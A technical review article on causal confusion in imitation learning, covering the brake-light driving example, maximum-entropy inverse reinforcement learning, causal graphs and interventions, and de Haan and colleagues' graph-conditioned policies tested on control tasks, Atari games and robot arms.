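# Causal confusion in behavioral cloning and what it teaches about inferring rewards from demonstrations

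## Behavioral cloning, reward inference and the brake-light example

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert, so nobody has to write rules or a score to maximize. Its two main forms are behavioral cloning, which copies the expert's actions, and inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the expert's goals. Causal confusion is a failure known mostly from cloning, in which the learned behavior comes to depend on something that accompanies the expert's actions without causing them. The usual example involves a car and comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019).

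Two neural networks with the same architecture learn to drive from the same recordings of a human driver. One receives the full camera image, which shows the dashboard and the view through the windshield. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both reproduce the driver's recorded actions with low error, but only the network with the masked dashboard drives well on the road. The dashboard has an indicator light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes, and the network that sees it has learned to brake when the light is on, treating an effect of braking as its cause. The masked network cannot see the light, so it has to use what is visible through the windshield, such as a pedestrian.

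This is an illustration and not a road test. De Haan and colleagues took their own measurements on simulated control tasks and Atari games.

The brake light can predict the driver's braking on almost every frame. Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second, the driver brakes once a minute for two seconds, and the light in each frame reflects the pedal one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong on only two of that minute's 600 frames: the first frame of the stop and the first frame after it. The first error falls on the frame in which the driver saw a reason to stop. When the rule controls the car, the light is off at the start, so the rule does not brake, the light stays off, and the car never brakes. A real network would combine the light with other cues and its failure would be less clear-cut, but training would still push it to rely on the light.

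What makes the result odd is that the worse driver had more information. The 2018 workshop version of *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* rules out two familiar explanations. Overfitting means that a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones from the same source, whereas the light would go on predicting the driver's braking in fresh recordings. Nor did the extra input make training harder, since both networks reach the same training error. (The 2019 paper mostly uses the name "causal misidentification" for the same thing.)

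### Copying the driver

A demonstration is a recorded run of the expert: a sequence of observations, each paired with the action the expert took. A policy is a rule that maps an observation to an action, or to a probability for each action. Behavioral cloning finds a policy by ordinary supervised learning, the same procedure that trains a network to label photographs. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, a paper on using drivers' and players' eye movements against causal confusion, write the loss as an average over the $N$ recorded pairs of observation $o_i$ and action $a_i$:

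$$L(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(\pi(o_i),a_i\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. Usually $\ell$ is the squared error for a continuous action such as a steering angle, and the cross-entropy for a discrete choice such as whether to brake. Minimizing the cross-entropy makes the driver's recorded actions as probable as possible under the policy. The learner receives observation–action pairs and returns a policy. The formula includes neither the driver's reason for braking nor what happens on the road afterwards.

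The standard check on such a policy is its held-out error, the same loss computed on demonstrations kept back from training. This check is sound when the inputs in use resemble those in training. In driving they may not, because the driver's actions shaped the recorded images, while the policy's own actions shape the images it meets later. This difference is called distributional shift, or covariate shift when only the distribution of inputs changes and the right response to each input stays the same. The usual consequence, according to *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (Zare, Kebria and colleagues, 2023), is that a cloned policy that drifts away from the demonstrated situations has never learned how to get back. Similarly, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that a robot's slightly misaligned grasp can lead to observations that no demonstration covers, so a low imitation error does not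 guarantee success in use.

A car that has drifted onto the verge faces a view that no recording contains. In the brake-light example, a dark dashboard and a pedestrian are each familiar, but the relation between the light and the right action has changed. In the recordings, a dark light nearly always meant that the driver saw no need to brake, but when the clone is driving, it means only that the clone has not braked. Researchers disagree about whether this problem should have its own causal name or is one more case of shifted inputs.

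### Inferring what the driver wants

A reward function assigns each situation, or each whole trajectory (a sequence of situations and actions), a number that measures how good it is. Reinforcement learning takes a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead uses the expert's behavior to look for a reward function under which that behavior would be optimal or close to it. A second step then optimizes the inferred reward to get a policy.

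The obvious difficulty is that the answer is not unique. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, calls the problem ill-posed because infinitely many rewards could explain the same behavior. One of them is useless: if every situation is worth zero, then any driving at all is optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed a way to choose in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each trajectory $\zeta$ by a list of feature counts $f_\zeta$, for instance miles of highway and number of hard left turns, and take the reward to be a weighted sum of them, $\theta^\top f_\zeta$. The probability that the driver takes trajectory $\zeta$ is then proportional to the exponential of its reward:

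$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

The normalizer $Z(\theta)$ sums the same exponential over every possible trajectory, so that the probabilities sum to one. (If actions have random outcomes, each term is also multiplied by the probabilities of those outcomes.) Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely. Suppose a driver approaching a crossing can only stop, with reward 2, or drive on, with reward 0. The model gives stopping a probability of $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 88%. It therefore allows for a driver who is usually right and sometimes careless, which a strict assumption of optimality does not.

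The name comes from the argument for the formula. Many distributions over trajectories reproduce the driver's average feature counts, and the formula gives the one with the greatest entropy, which builds in no preference beyond what those averages require. To fit the weights, the learner maximizes the probability of the demonstrations. The gradient is the driver's average feature counts minus the expected counts under the model. If the driver makes fewer hard left turns than the model predicts, the weight on hard left turns goes down. Fitting stops when the two sets of counts agree. At that point the learner does as well as the driver under any reward that is a weighted sum of those features.

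Ziebart and colleagues tried this on 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, using over 100,000 miles of GPS traces collected in twelve weeks and 22 features describing roads and turns. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a baseline that picked the fastest route by expected travel time. This is a good result, but it measures only prediction, and the network that relies on the dashboard brake light would also pass a held-out prediction test.

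An IRL learner receives demonstrations, along with a model of the environment or a chance to act in it, and returns a reward function.

Preference-based reward learning starts from different data. A person looks at two behaviors, $A$ and $B$, and judges which is better. The common way to connect such judgments to a reward $R$ is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}$$

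In learning from preferences, the learner receives pairs of behaviors with a judgment on each pair, and returns a reward function. The probability that the judge prefers one behavior follows the maximum-entropy model with only two possible trajectories, so rewards of 2 and 0 again give 88%. The two methods are not interchangeable, because a driver chooses among all the courses the car could have taken, while a judge compares two clips that someone else selected. More importantly, the driver's braking turns on the brake light in the next frame, whereas the judge's verdict doesn't change the clips. Findings about preferences therefore apply to demonstrations only by analogy.

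### Observing the light and setting it

A causal graph can show that the light "does not cause" braking. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, read an arrow to mean that the variable at its tail is an input in determining the value of the variable at its head. In the car, an arrow runs from the pedestrian to the brake and another from the brake to the light, but none runs from the light to the brake.

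The brake light predicts braking because both depend on what happened a moment earlier. A pedestrian in the road made the driver brake then, and that braking is why the light is on now. The same pedestrian is probably still in the road, so the driver is braking now too. A variable that influences two others, and so makes them correlated, is called a confounder. For de Haan and colleagues, the confounder is the previous observation and action together.

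This confounder is visible in the recordings. Bareinboim and colleagues also give a driving example with a hidden confounder, one the learner does not see. Drones film a highway from above, and the footage does not record tail lights. The driver being filmed accelerates when the car ahead is not slowing down and holds back when it is. In their simplified version, the car ahead slows half the time and the driver always responds correctly. A clone that cannot see the tail light can only copy how often the driver accelerates, so it accelerates at random half the time and collects half the driver's reward. Unlike the dashboard network, which fails with more in view than it needs, this clone fails because it sees too little. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the confounder in the dashboard case as hidden too, with the road hazard causing both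 the braking and the light. That fits a camera that misses the hazard, but it fits the original example less well, because there the pedestrian is visible through the windshield and the network could have used it.

The other piece of vocabulary is the difference between observing a variable and setting it. Take the driver who brakes for 20 frames out of every 600. The light is on in 20 frames as well, one frame later, and the driver is braking in 19 of them. So the probability of braking, given that one observes the light on, is 95%:

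$$P(\text{brake}\mid \text{light on})=0.95$$

Now suppose a mechanic rewires the lamp so that it is always on. The driver pays no attention to it and brakes as often as before, in one frame out of thirty:

$$P(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{light on}))\approx 0.03$$

The $do$ marks an intervention, meaning that somebody sets the variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. On the graph, intervening on the lamp removes the arrows that point into it and leaves every other arrow in place. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) defines confounding as a difference between the two probabilities.

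Behavioral cloning estimates the observed probability of the driver's action given an observation. De Haan and colleagues argue that a policy instead needs the probability of the driver's action when something outside sets the observation, because they treat any shift in the observations as an intervention on them. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) distinguishes how the expert would act if someone set the state from how the learned policy would behave in an environment that generates its data differently. The brake-light example treats these two questions as one, which is harmless there but may not be in other cases.

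The 2018 version acknowledges that rewiring the lamp may be impossible in practice. De Haan and colleagues propose to work around this by training one network to cover every candidate set of causes, and using targeted experiments to choose among them.

So far, the learner has copied how the driver uses the pedal. If it instead infers what the driver wants, does the brake light still mislead it, and do the same remedies help? The driver presumably wants to arrive and to hit nobody, and neither aim involves the lamp, so there is some reason to hope that inferring those aims would be safer. Zare and colleagues consider inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) less sensitive to covariate shift than cloning, because the policy trains by acting and can learn to recover from its mistakes. In an appendix, de Haan and colleagues also report that generative adversarial imitation learning, which Bareinboim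 and colleagues class with IRL, did not do significantly worse when they added the nuisance input, although it needed many interactions with the environment. But the lit lamp accompanies nearly every careful stop in the recordings, and infinitely many rewards fit the same driving. Some of those rewards may assign value to the lamp, and an optimizer would then pursue it.

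## When extra observations make a cloned policy worse

Whether inferring a driver's aims avoids the brake-light problem depends on what goes wrong in cloning. De Haan and colleagues define the problem with a causal graph of a single time step. At step $t$ the learner sees $n$ features, $X^t=(X^t_1,\dots,X^t_n)$, each a separate factor such as the brake light or the pedestrian, and the expert takes an action $A^t$. The node $Z^t=(X^{t-1},A^{t-1})$ holds the previous observation and action. Arrows run from $Z^t$ to every current feature, because the previous observation and action together produce the current observation. Only some of the features have an arrow to $A^t$. These cause the expert's action, and the rest are nuisance variables.

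No arrow runs straight from $Z^t$ to $A^t$, so the past affects the driver only through what is there now. A nuisance variable can still predict the action, by a detour through the past:

$$\text{light}^t \leftarrow Z^t \rightarrow \text{pedestrian}^t \rightarrow A^t$$

Intervening to set the features breaks this path but leaves the arrow from the pedestrian to the braking. Under this definition, causal confusion occurs when a cloned policy fails because it has misidentified the causes of the expert's actions.

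De Haan and colleagues also prove that a learner with the wrong causal graph cannot be fully robust, meaning that it cannot correctly predict the expert's action under every setting of the features that someone might impose. If all its predictions were correct, the features that made no difference to them would be the ones with no arrow into the action, so the learner's graph would have to match the expert's. The proof assumes faithfulness, which means that the graph shows every independence among the variables. This assumption can fail if two effects cancel exactly.

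### A pedestrian, a detector and a light

An invented example shows why a good learner comes to rely on the light. A pedestrian is either in front of the car or not, and this changes from one frame to the next with probability 5%, so over a long drive a pedestrian is there half the time. The expert brakes exactly when a pedestrian is there. The clone has two inputs. A detector, which stands in for what a network can detect in a camera image, is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. A light shows whether the expert braked in the previous frame.

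Take a frame in which the light is on and the detector is silent. The light means that a pedestrian was there one frame ago, which makes the odds 19 to 1 that one is there now. A silent detector is nine times as likely without a pedestrian as with one. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

$$\frac{P(\text{pedestrian}\mid\text{light on, detector silent})}{P(\text{no pedestrian}\mid\text{light on, detector silent})}=\frac{0.95}{0.05}\times\frac{0.10}{0.90}=\frac{19}{9}$$

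That is a probability of about 68%, so the best guess is still that the expert brakes. The other cases can be worked out the same way.

| Light | Detector | Share of frames | Probability that the expert brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | fires | 43% | 99.4% |
| on | silent | 7% | 67.9% |
| off | fires | 7% | 32.1% |
| off | silent | 43% | 0.6% |

In every row, the light shows the more likely action. The most accurate predictor therefore copies the light and ignores the detector. It is right on 95% of held-out frames, compared with 90% for a clone that uses only the detector.

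When the clone drives, the light shows the clone's own last action. If the light is off at the start, the clone never brakes, like the car with the dashboard light. It agrees with the expert only on the half of frames where nobody is in the road. The clone with only the detector still agrees on 90% of frames.

More recordings of the same kind would not help, because copying would remain the best possible rule however many there were. The light predicts the action better than the detector does because it reflects what the expert saw a moment ago, and the expert sees better than the detector. Copying is more accurate whenever the action is more likely to stay the same from one frame to the next than the detector is to be right. A faster camera makes this worse. At twice the frame rate, the pedestrian would appear or leave with a probability of about 2.5% per frame, so the light would be a better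 predictor than even a detector that is right 97% of the time.

The clone fails completely only if it always takes the likelier action. A clone that samples its action from the probabilities in the table brakes in 32% of the frames in which the detector fires and the light is off, so it does start braking. When driving, it would agree with the expert on 82% of frames, the same as a sampling clone that uses only the detector. On held-out recordings, the clone with the light scores 93% and the one without it scores 82%, so the light improves agreement only on the recordings.

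### The previous action in five control tasks

De Haan and colleagues created much the same situation in five simulated tasks: MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to hop forward; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task they trained an expert by reinforcement learning, recorded it, and cloned it twice with the same architecture and demonstrations. One clone also saw the expert's previous action, given as an extra state variable in MountainCar and Hopper and as a digit drawn on the screen in the Atari games. The other clone saw random noise in place of the extra variable, or the unaltered screen.

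Both clones reached near-zero error on held-out recordings. When they acted, the clone that was not given the previous action approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew. The clone that was given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never did. In Pong, the clone given the previous action had lower validation loss but collected less reward, so anyone choosing between the two by validation loss would have picked the worse player.

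In MountainCar, the previous action carried 0.654 bits of information about the expert's action, while the two real state variables carried 0.377 and 0.707. By this measure, the nuisance variable predicts the expert's action better than one of the true causes does.

These experiments isolate the effect well, but the experimenters added the misleading input themselves, and the experts were trained programs. De Haan and colleagues describe that input as a proxy for memory and other knowledge about the past. Banayeeanzade and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 using 1,160 minutes of human play across 15 Atari games. Plain cloning scored lower on all 15 when the screen showed the previous action. The loss was about a quarter of the score in a typical game, but 64% in DemonAttack and only 1% in Freeway.

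Their remedy uses an eye tracker to record where people look as they play, and adds a term to the loss that pushes the network's strongest activations toward those places. When the previous action was shown on the screen as a digit, this raised the clone's score by an average of 27%. In CARLA, a driving simulator, the gain was about 8% on both training routes and new ones. Still, in 11 of the 15 games, the gaze-trained clone that saw the digit scored below a plain clone that had never seen it. Gaze helps when the misleading cue sits in a corner that nobody looks at, but it is less useful when the ball's movement over several frames reveals the player's last action. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design their method for confusion over time.

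### Driving with a record of the car's own path

Confusion over time matters more in practice, because a designer has good reasons to give a policy some history. A car's recent path shows how fast it is going and whether it is turning. Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, tried this in Grand Theft Auto V. They recorded 2.5 million frames of the game's own navigation system driving, and trained networks to imitate it from the front camera image and an overhead plan of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In some versions the plan also showed the car's past positions. They then tested each policy at eight places that were not in the training data, and the game's AI took over whenever the car was stuck for 30 seconds.

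| Orientation of the plan | Past positions shown | Held-out perplexity | Distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| direction of travel | no | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |
| direction of travel | yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| north up | no | 0.969 | 235.85 | 2.46 |
| north up | yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 6.60 |

Wang and colleagues use "perplexity" to mean the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions on held-out recordings, so lower perplexity means better prediction. When the plan view included the car's own past, the policies predicted the expert better but drove worse, regardless of the view's orientation. Adding a coarse road map also shortened the distance between interventions, but it slightly worsened perplexity too, so the usual held-out check would have given some warning.

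De Haan and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues' direction-of-travel results as strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic settings. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the collision figures vary widely (6.49 ± 5.72 with history and 3.38 ± 2.55 without) and nobody altered the displayed path to check whether the policy was copying it. Wang and colleagues blame behavioral cloning's tendency to overfit to the expert's data. The result is hard to attribute to a lack of recovery examples, though, because they disturbed the expert's controls every 30 seconds so that the recordings would include recoveries, and the policy still did worse with history.

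### Robot arms in 2025 and 2026

The networks in these older experiments output one action at a time. Many current policies for robot arms are diffusion policies, which refine random numbers into a short sequence of actions, called a chunk. Most of them take as input only the current camera image or the last few, largely because researchers have repeatedly found that a longer history lowers the success rate.

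Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, tested whether copying past actions is still the reason that policies do worse with more history. They ran policies in three simulated tasks, trained a small network to predict each action from the one before it, and did the same for the expert's demonstrations. They then divided the expert's prediction error by the policy's. A ratio above 1 means the policy's actions are easier to predict from its previous actions than the expert's are. Older regression policies, which output a single best guess, scored above 1, as the pedestrian example suggests they would. Diffusion policies scored ten to a hundred times below 1. They relied too little on their past actions, yet their success rate still fell when they saw more history, so copying the last action cannot be the whole explanation.

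Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, report the clearest recent case on physical robots. They chose four tasks that a robot cannot solve reliably without memory, such as searching drawers for a key or putting exactly two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl. A diffusion policy that saw only the current images succeeded in 14.4% of trials on average. Adding a plain history of past images lowered the average to 12.8%. History helped in two tasks but hurt in the other two, including the drawer search, where success fell from 11.1% to zero. In the marshmallow task, the policy with history sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, or went back for more after a successful grasp, as if replaying a demonstration.

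Sobol Mark and colleagues also ran a simulated test relevant to any remedy that starts by identifying the right variables. The robot had to enter a seven-digit password on buttons that changed places, so it needed to know how many it had already pressed. Adding a training loss for predicting this number made the network's predictions more accurate on new expert recordings. On the policy's own runs, however, the loss reduced prediction accuracy from 86% to 18% and the success rate from 56% to 19%. Although the loss targeted the right variable, the network still predicted it from cues that held only while the expert was in control.

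They attribute this to poor coverage, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with length and near-perfect demonstrations include only a small fraction of them. Their own method keeps a few key moments, such as the instant when a drawer opens, and discards the other frames, so that the histories the policy sees when it runs look more like those in training. It averaged 53.6% on the four tasks. On one of them, replacing a mug in a coffee machine, a policy using the plain history did as well once it had enough demonstrations.

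Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) go further in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, arguing that the field has exaggerated the problem. They trained close to 200 policies, varying the task, architecture, amount of data and history length. With a suitable architecture, policies lifted an object equally well at every history length, even with half the usual data. In two harder tasks, long histories lowered success when data were scarce, but this drop shrank as they added demonstrations. One widely used architecture failed badly with long histories, and they suggest that it accounts for some of the earlier pessimism. They also trained a robot to do a version of the marshmallow task using a plain history of 92 frames and 100 demonstrations, though they acknowledge that their different robot and setting may explain the success.

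More data would not help in the pedestrian example, because the detector is noisier than the light no matter how many frames the learner sees. If more data fixes a robot policy, its cameras probably do show enough to determine the right action, and the smaller set of demonstrations probably failed to rule out enough wrong cues. Agarwal and colleagues lean toward this explanation. They suspect that policies with long histories overfit and then drift further from the demonstrations, and they note that nobody has yet rigorously established how far causal confusion applies to diffusion policies. The 2019 experiments are consistent with both explanations, since more demonstrations allowed some of the confounded clones to catch up but not others.

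Like history, a robot arm's own joint or gripper positions can make a cloned policy worse, though policies usually receive them along with the camera images. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) reports that leaving them out raised average success on physical robots from 0% to 85% when the workspace height changed, and from 6% to 64% when things were shifted sideways. The paper's explanation is that a policy with access to the arm's position ties its movements to the trajectories in the training data. Without that input, the cameras must show everything the task requires, so the researchers used two wide-angle cameras on the wrist.

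Sometimes the misleading cue comes from how people collected the data rather than from past actions. In a bookshelf task from *CUPID* (2025), a method for choosing which demonstrations to keep, a robot pulls out a book horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lies on top of it. The training set contained equal numbers of both motions, but each appeared more often with a particular background color. The method traced failures back to the demonstrations behind them and picked out horizontal pulls in front of a white background. Filtering the data to restore the balance brought success to 84%. The color is a nuisance feature in every other respect, but its correlation with the motion didn't come from a loop of actions and observations, so the graph with $Z^t$ doesn't describe its source.

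*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) stretches the term "causal confusion" further. In its experiment, a simulated two-armed robot was trained to pass a red cube from one hand to the other, with six other cubes always in the same places on the table. The robot succeeded in 89% of trials with the six cubes present and 23% after they were removed. A version that learned which image features to ignore kept its success rate at 82%, and one trained with varying numbers and positions of cubes reached 91%.

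The simpler explanation for what they call causal confusion is that the robot had never seen a table without the cubes, which makes this ordinary covariate shift. Causal confusion would require the cubes to correlate with the expert's actions, and a cube that never moves cannot, except perhaps when an arm passes in front of it. Some researchers also attribute the brake light example to covariate shift.

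## Graph-conditioned policies and targeted interventions

Hiding the brake light from the network prevents the failure, whether or not one calls the failure causal. But someone has to know which input to hide, and the recordings don't show this. De Haan and colleagues identify the input by running a small number of trials with different inputs hidden.

### Why the recordings do not identify the causes

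It would be cheaper to do without the trials. Causal discovery, a branch of statistics, tries to recover causal graphs from existing data, and its best-known method, the PC algorithm, relies on tests of conditional independence. In the graph of a single time step, every misleading correlation between a feature and the action passes through $Z^t$, the previous observation and action. So a feature should count as a cause exactly when it carries information about the action that $Z^t$ does not already carry:

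$$X^t_i\rightarrow A^t\quad\text{if and only if}\quad I(X^t_i;A^t\mid Z^t)>0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information in bits. De Haan and colleagues tried this test on the version of MountainCar that includes the previous action.

| Feature | Information about the action | The same, given $Z^t$ |
|---|---|---|
| one state variable (a cause) | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| the other state variable (a cause) | 0.707 | 0.019 |
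| previous action (nuisance) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

The last column is close to zero throughout, so the test finds no causes. This is because the car's previous state and the previous push exactly determine its current state, so the current state adds no information once $Z^t$ is known. The previous action is part of $Z^t$, so its true value in the last column must be zero. The 0.027 is therefore estimation error, and both real causes score lower than that.

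The test depends on faithfulness, and an exact relationship violates that assumption by creating an independence that the graph doesn't show. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives the example of a chain of three variables in which the first completely determines the second, and the second influences the third. Given the first variable, the second provides no further information about the third, so the PC algorithm deletes the arrow between them and leaves the third variable with no cause.

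Exact relationships are common in recordings of behavior. De Haan and colleagues mention the frame of the car, which never changes in the camera image, and tasks in which a goal stays the same for a whole episode. Some passive methods look for exact relationships, but *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reports that the ones it reviews can narrow the answer only to a class of graphs that fit the data equally well. *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2021) makes the stronger claim that only interventions can identify a variable that others completely determine, because an intervention breaks its tie to them.

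In MountainCar, the assumed graph has no arrow from $Z^t$ to the action, so at least one current feature must be a cause of the action, but the recordings can't show which.

Interventions also appear in the theorem that a fully robust learner must have the right graph. Let $G^*$ be the expert's graph and $\hat G$ the learner's. Proposition 1 of de Haan and colleagues holds that

$$p_{G^*}(A\mid do(X))=p_{\hat G}(A\mid do(X))\ \text{ for all } X, A\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \hat G=G^*$$

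The proposition also assumes faithfulness, although the same paper attributes the failure of passive discovery to a violation of it. The two are compatible because the proof uses the assumption only for the case where someone has set all the features from outside, so it no longer matters that the past would have determined them. In that case, the assumption reduces to the milder requirement that each arrow into the action makes a detectable difference to it. The implication holds in only one direction, since a learner with the right graph can still respond badly to combinations of features it has never seen.

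### One network for every graph

A candidate graph is a list $G$ of $n$ zeros and ones, one for each feature, where a one means that the feature counts as a cause of the action. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ such lists. Training a separate policy for each would soon become impossible, so de Haan and colleagues train one network $f_\phi$ for all of them:

$$\pi_G(X)=f_\phi\big([X\odot G,\;G]\big)$$

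The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication of the two lists, which sets every feature outside the graph to zero. The square brackets join the masked features and the graph into one longer input. The network needs $G$ because a zero alone could mean either that the brake light is off or that the graph excludes the light.

Training is ordinary behavioral cloning with one change. For each recorded pair of observation and action, the learner draws $G$ uniformly at random and adjusts the network to reduce the average loss:

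$$\mathbb{E}_G\Big[\ell\big(f_\phi([X_i\odot G,\;G]),\,A_i\big)\Big]$$

During training, the random graph sometimes leaves out the light, so the network has to predict the driver's braking from the other inputs, and sometimes leaves out the pedestrian, so the network has to use the light. After training, setting the light's entry in $G$ to zero gives a policy that ignores the light.

None of this shows which policy is right, and the light-copying policy still looks excellent on recordings. De Haan and colleagues also tried a more elaborate version that samples graphs according to how well they fit the demonstrations, favoring those with few causes. This gave the later search a head start in MountainCar but no advantage in Hopper, and they credit the method's success mainly to the search.

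### Scoring graphs by running the policies

The learner can choose among the graphs by running the policies and recording how well each one does. De Haan and colleagues call this policy-execution mode. It repeats three steps:

1. Draw a graph $G$ from the current distribution over graphs, which at the start gives every feature an even chance of being included.
2. Let $\pi_G$ act for one whole episode and record the return $R_G$, the sum of the rewards in that episode.
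3. Refit a model that predicts the return from the graph, and update the distribution to favor graphs with a high predicted return.

The model in the third step is what makes the search affordable. It assumes that each feature adds a fixed amount to the return, or takes a fixed amount away, whatever else the graph includes:

$$R_G\approx\langle w,G\rangle+b=\sum_i w_iG_i+b$$

Linear regression on the episodes so far supplies the weights. The learner then includes each feature independently, with probability

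$$P(G_i=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w_i/\tau}}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how much the search continues to explore. At the end, it keeps every feature with a positive weight. For 30 features, there are about a billion graphs but only 31 numbers to estimate.

The invented car with a noisy pedestrian detector and a light that shows the last braking decision has four possible graphs. Suppose each policy takes the more likely action, the light is off at the start, and the return is the percentage of frames in which the car acts as the expert would.

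| Inputs in the graph | Actual return | Return under the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 50 | 60 |
| detector | 90 | 80 |
| light | 50 | 40 |
| both | 50 | 60 |

After one episode with each graph, the regression gives the detector a weight of +20 and the light a weight of −20. Every prediction in the last column is wrong, but the best graph still ranks first. With $\tau=10$, the next graph would include the detector with probability 88% and the light with probability 12%.

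Additivity is not always this harmless, because the model has no term for combinations of features and can undervalue one that helps only alongside another. De Haan and colleagues defend treating the features as independent by pointing out that the search ends with a single graph, and a distribution concentrated on one graph is always independent. That is true, but it doesn't guarantee that the regression leads to the best graph.

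### Asking the expert where the policies disagree

The other way to choose a graph, expert-query mode, requires an expert who can answer questions. The learner first acts with a mixture of all its policies and collects the states it reaches. It scores each state by how much the individual policies differ from the mixture there:

$$D(X)=\mathbb{E}_G\Big[D_{KL}\big(\pi_G(X),\,\pi_{\text{mix}}(X)\big)\Big]$$

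$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The learner asks the expert what to do in the states with the highest scores. It then scores graphs by how well their policies predict the answers, using the same linear model as before. (The published pseudocode fits the weights to the prediction loss itself, which would favor the worst graphs, so the loss needs a minus sign.)

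In the car example, the policies disagree most when the two inputs conflict, such as when the detector fires and the light is off. These frames need to come from the learner's own driving, because the expert brakes in only 32% of such frames in the recordings, and asking the expert about those again would repeat the misleading data. If the learner drives instead, choosing a graph at random for every frame and sampling its actions, the light matches the presence of a pedestrian only about 66% of the time. The expert would then brake in about 83% of the frames in which the detector fires and the light is off. A policy that relies on the detector predicts those answers well, unlike one that relies on the light.

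DAgger, the standard remedy for distributional shift in cloning, also asks the expert what to do in states that the learner reaches. It adds the answers to the training data, retrains the policy and repeats. Expert-query mode should need fewer answers than DAgger because it uses them only to choose among policies that the network has already learned.

### How well the search worked

De Haan and colleagues tested both modes on the tasks in which access to the previous action had made the clones perform worse. In MountainCar and Hopper, policy execution closed most of the gap to a clone that had never seen the previous action, and it took only tens of episodes. Generative adversarial imitation learning needed about 1,500 episodes to match the result in Hopper. They also checked that the search had kept the true causes and dropped the previous action. MountainCar has only three features, so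 one could try all eight possible graphs. The linear model was more useful in Hopper, where 14 features allow 16,384 graphs.

Querying the expert also identified the right graph in both tasks, but closed only part of the gap. It still outperformed DAgger with the same small number of queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar rewards.

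Individual pixels in Atari games can't sensibly be treated as causes, so de Haan and colleagues first trained a β-VAE, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. A training penalty encourages each number to track a separate aspect of the scene. The lists had 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. The compression itself lowered performance somewhat. Measured against a clone with the same compression and no digit on the screen, policy execution closed the performance gap in Pong and UpNDown and narrowed it in Enduro.

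"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" also tests whether random masking would have been enough without a search. The same network with every feature switched on did better than the plain confounded clone in UpNDown, but not in Pong or Enduro. To check the search's result in Pong, the researchers replaced the features it had marked as nuisances with random values and rebuilt the image. The ball and paddles stayed in place while the digit changed or became unreadable, which is good evidence that the search had identified the nuisance features correctly.

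Expert queries were ineffective in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for the true reward. A policy can match the expert's answers on most of the chosen states and still lose points through a few bad moves.

Later researchers had less success with the Atari version. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) reimplemented it, since the public code covered only MountainCar, and tested it on 27 games with the previous action drawn on the screen. With the β-VAE as originally described, the policy predicted actions no better than chance, so the researchers added action prediction to the β-VAE's training. Without any trials in the environment, the method's median score was 36.2%, compared with 44.1% for plain cloning, on a scale where random play is 0% and human play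 is 100%. In the six games where they tried it, a hundred episodes of policy execution improved scores only slightly.

OREO, a rival method, scored 51.2%. It groups parts of the image that look like the same object and hides whole groups at random during training, with no search afterwards. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced OREO, which also gave the policy one frame, whereas the 2019 experiments gave it two. Still, the result suggests that the search depends heavily on the features it can choose from.

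### When one feature mixes several causes

De Haan and colleagues tested this dependence by applying a fixed random rotation to the three inputs of the confounded MountainCar task, so that each new input blended the two state variables with the previous action. The rotated inputs contain the same information, but a mask can no longer remove the previous action without also removing part of what the policy needs. They allowed 30 episodes of policy execution or 20 expert queries. A reward closer to zero is better.

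| Search | Separate features | Rotated features |
|---|---|---|
| Policy execution | −137 | −145 |
| Expert queries | −140 | −165 |

The loss is modest for policy execution and larger for expert queries. Searching by return can still find the mask that works best, even if no mask corresponds to the true causes. The test is mild because it has only three inputs, and the figures include no measure of spread.

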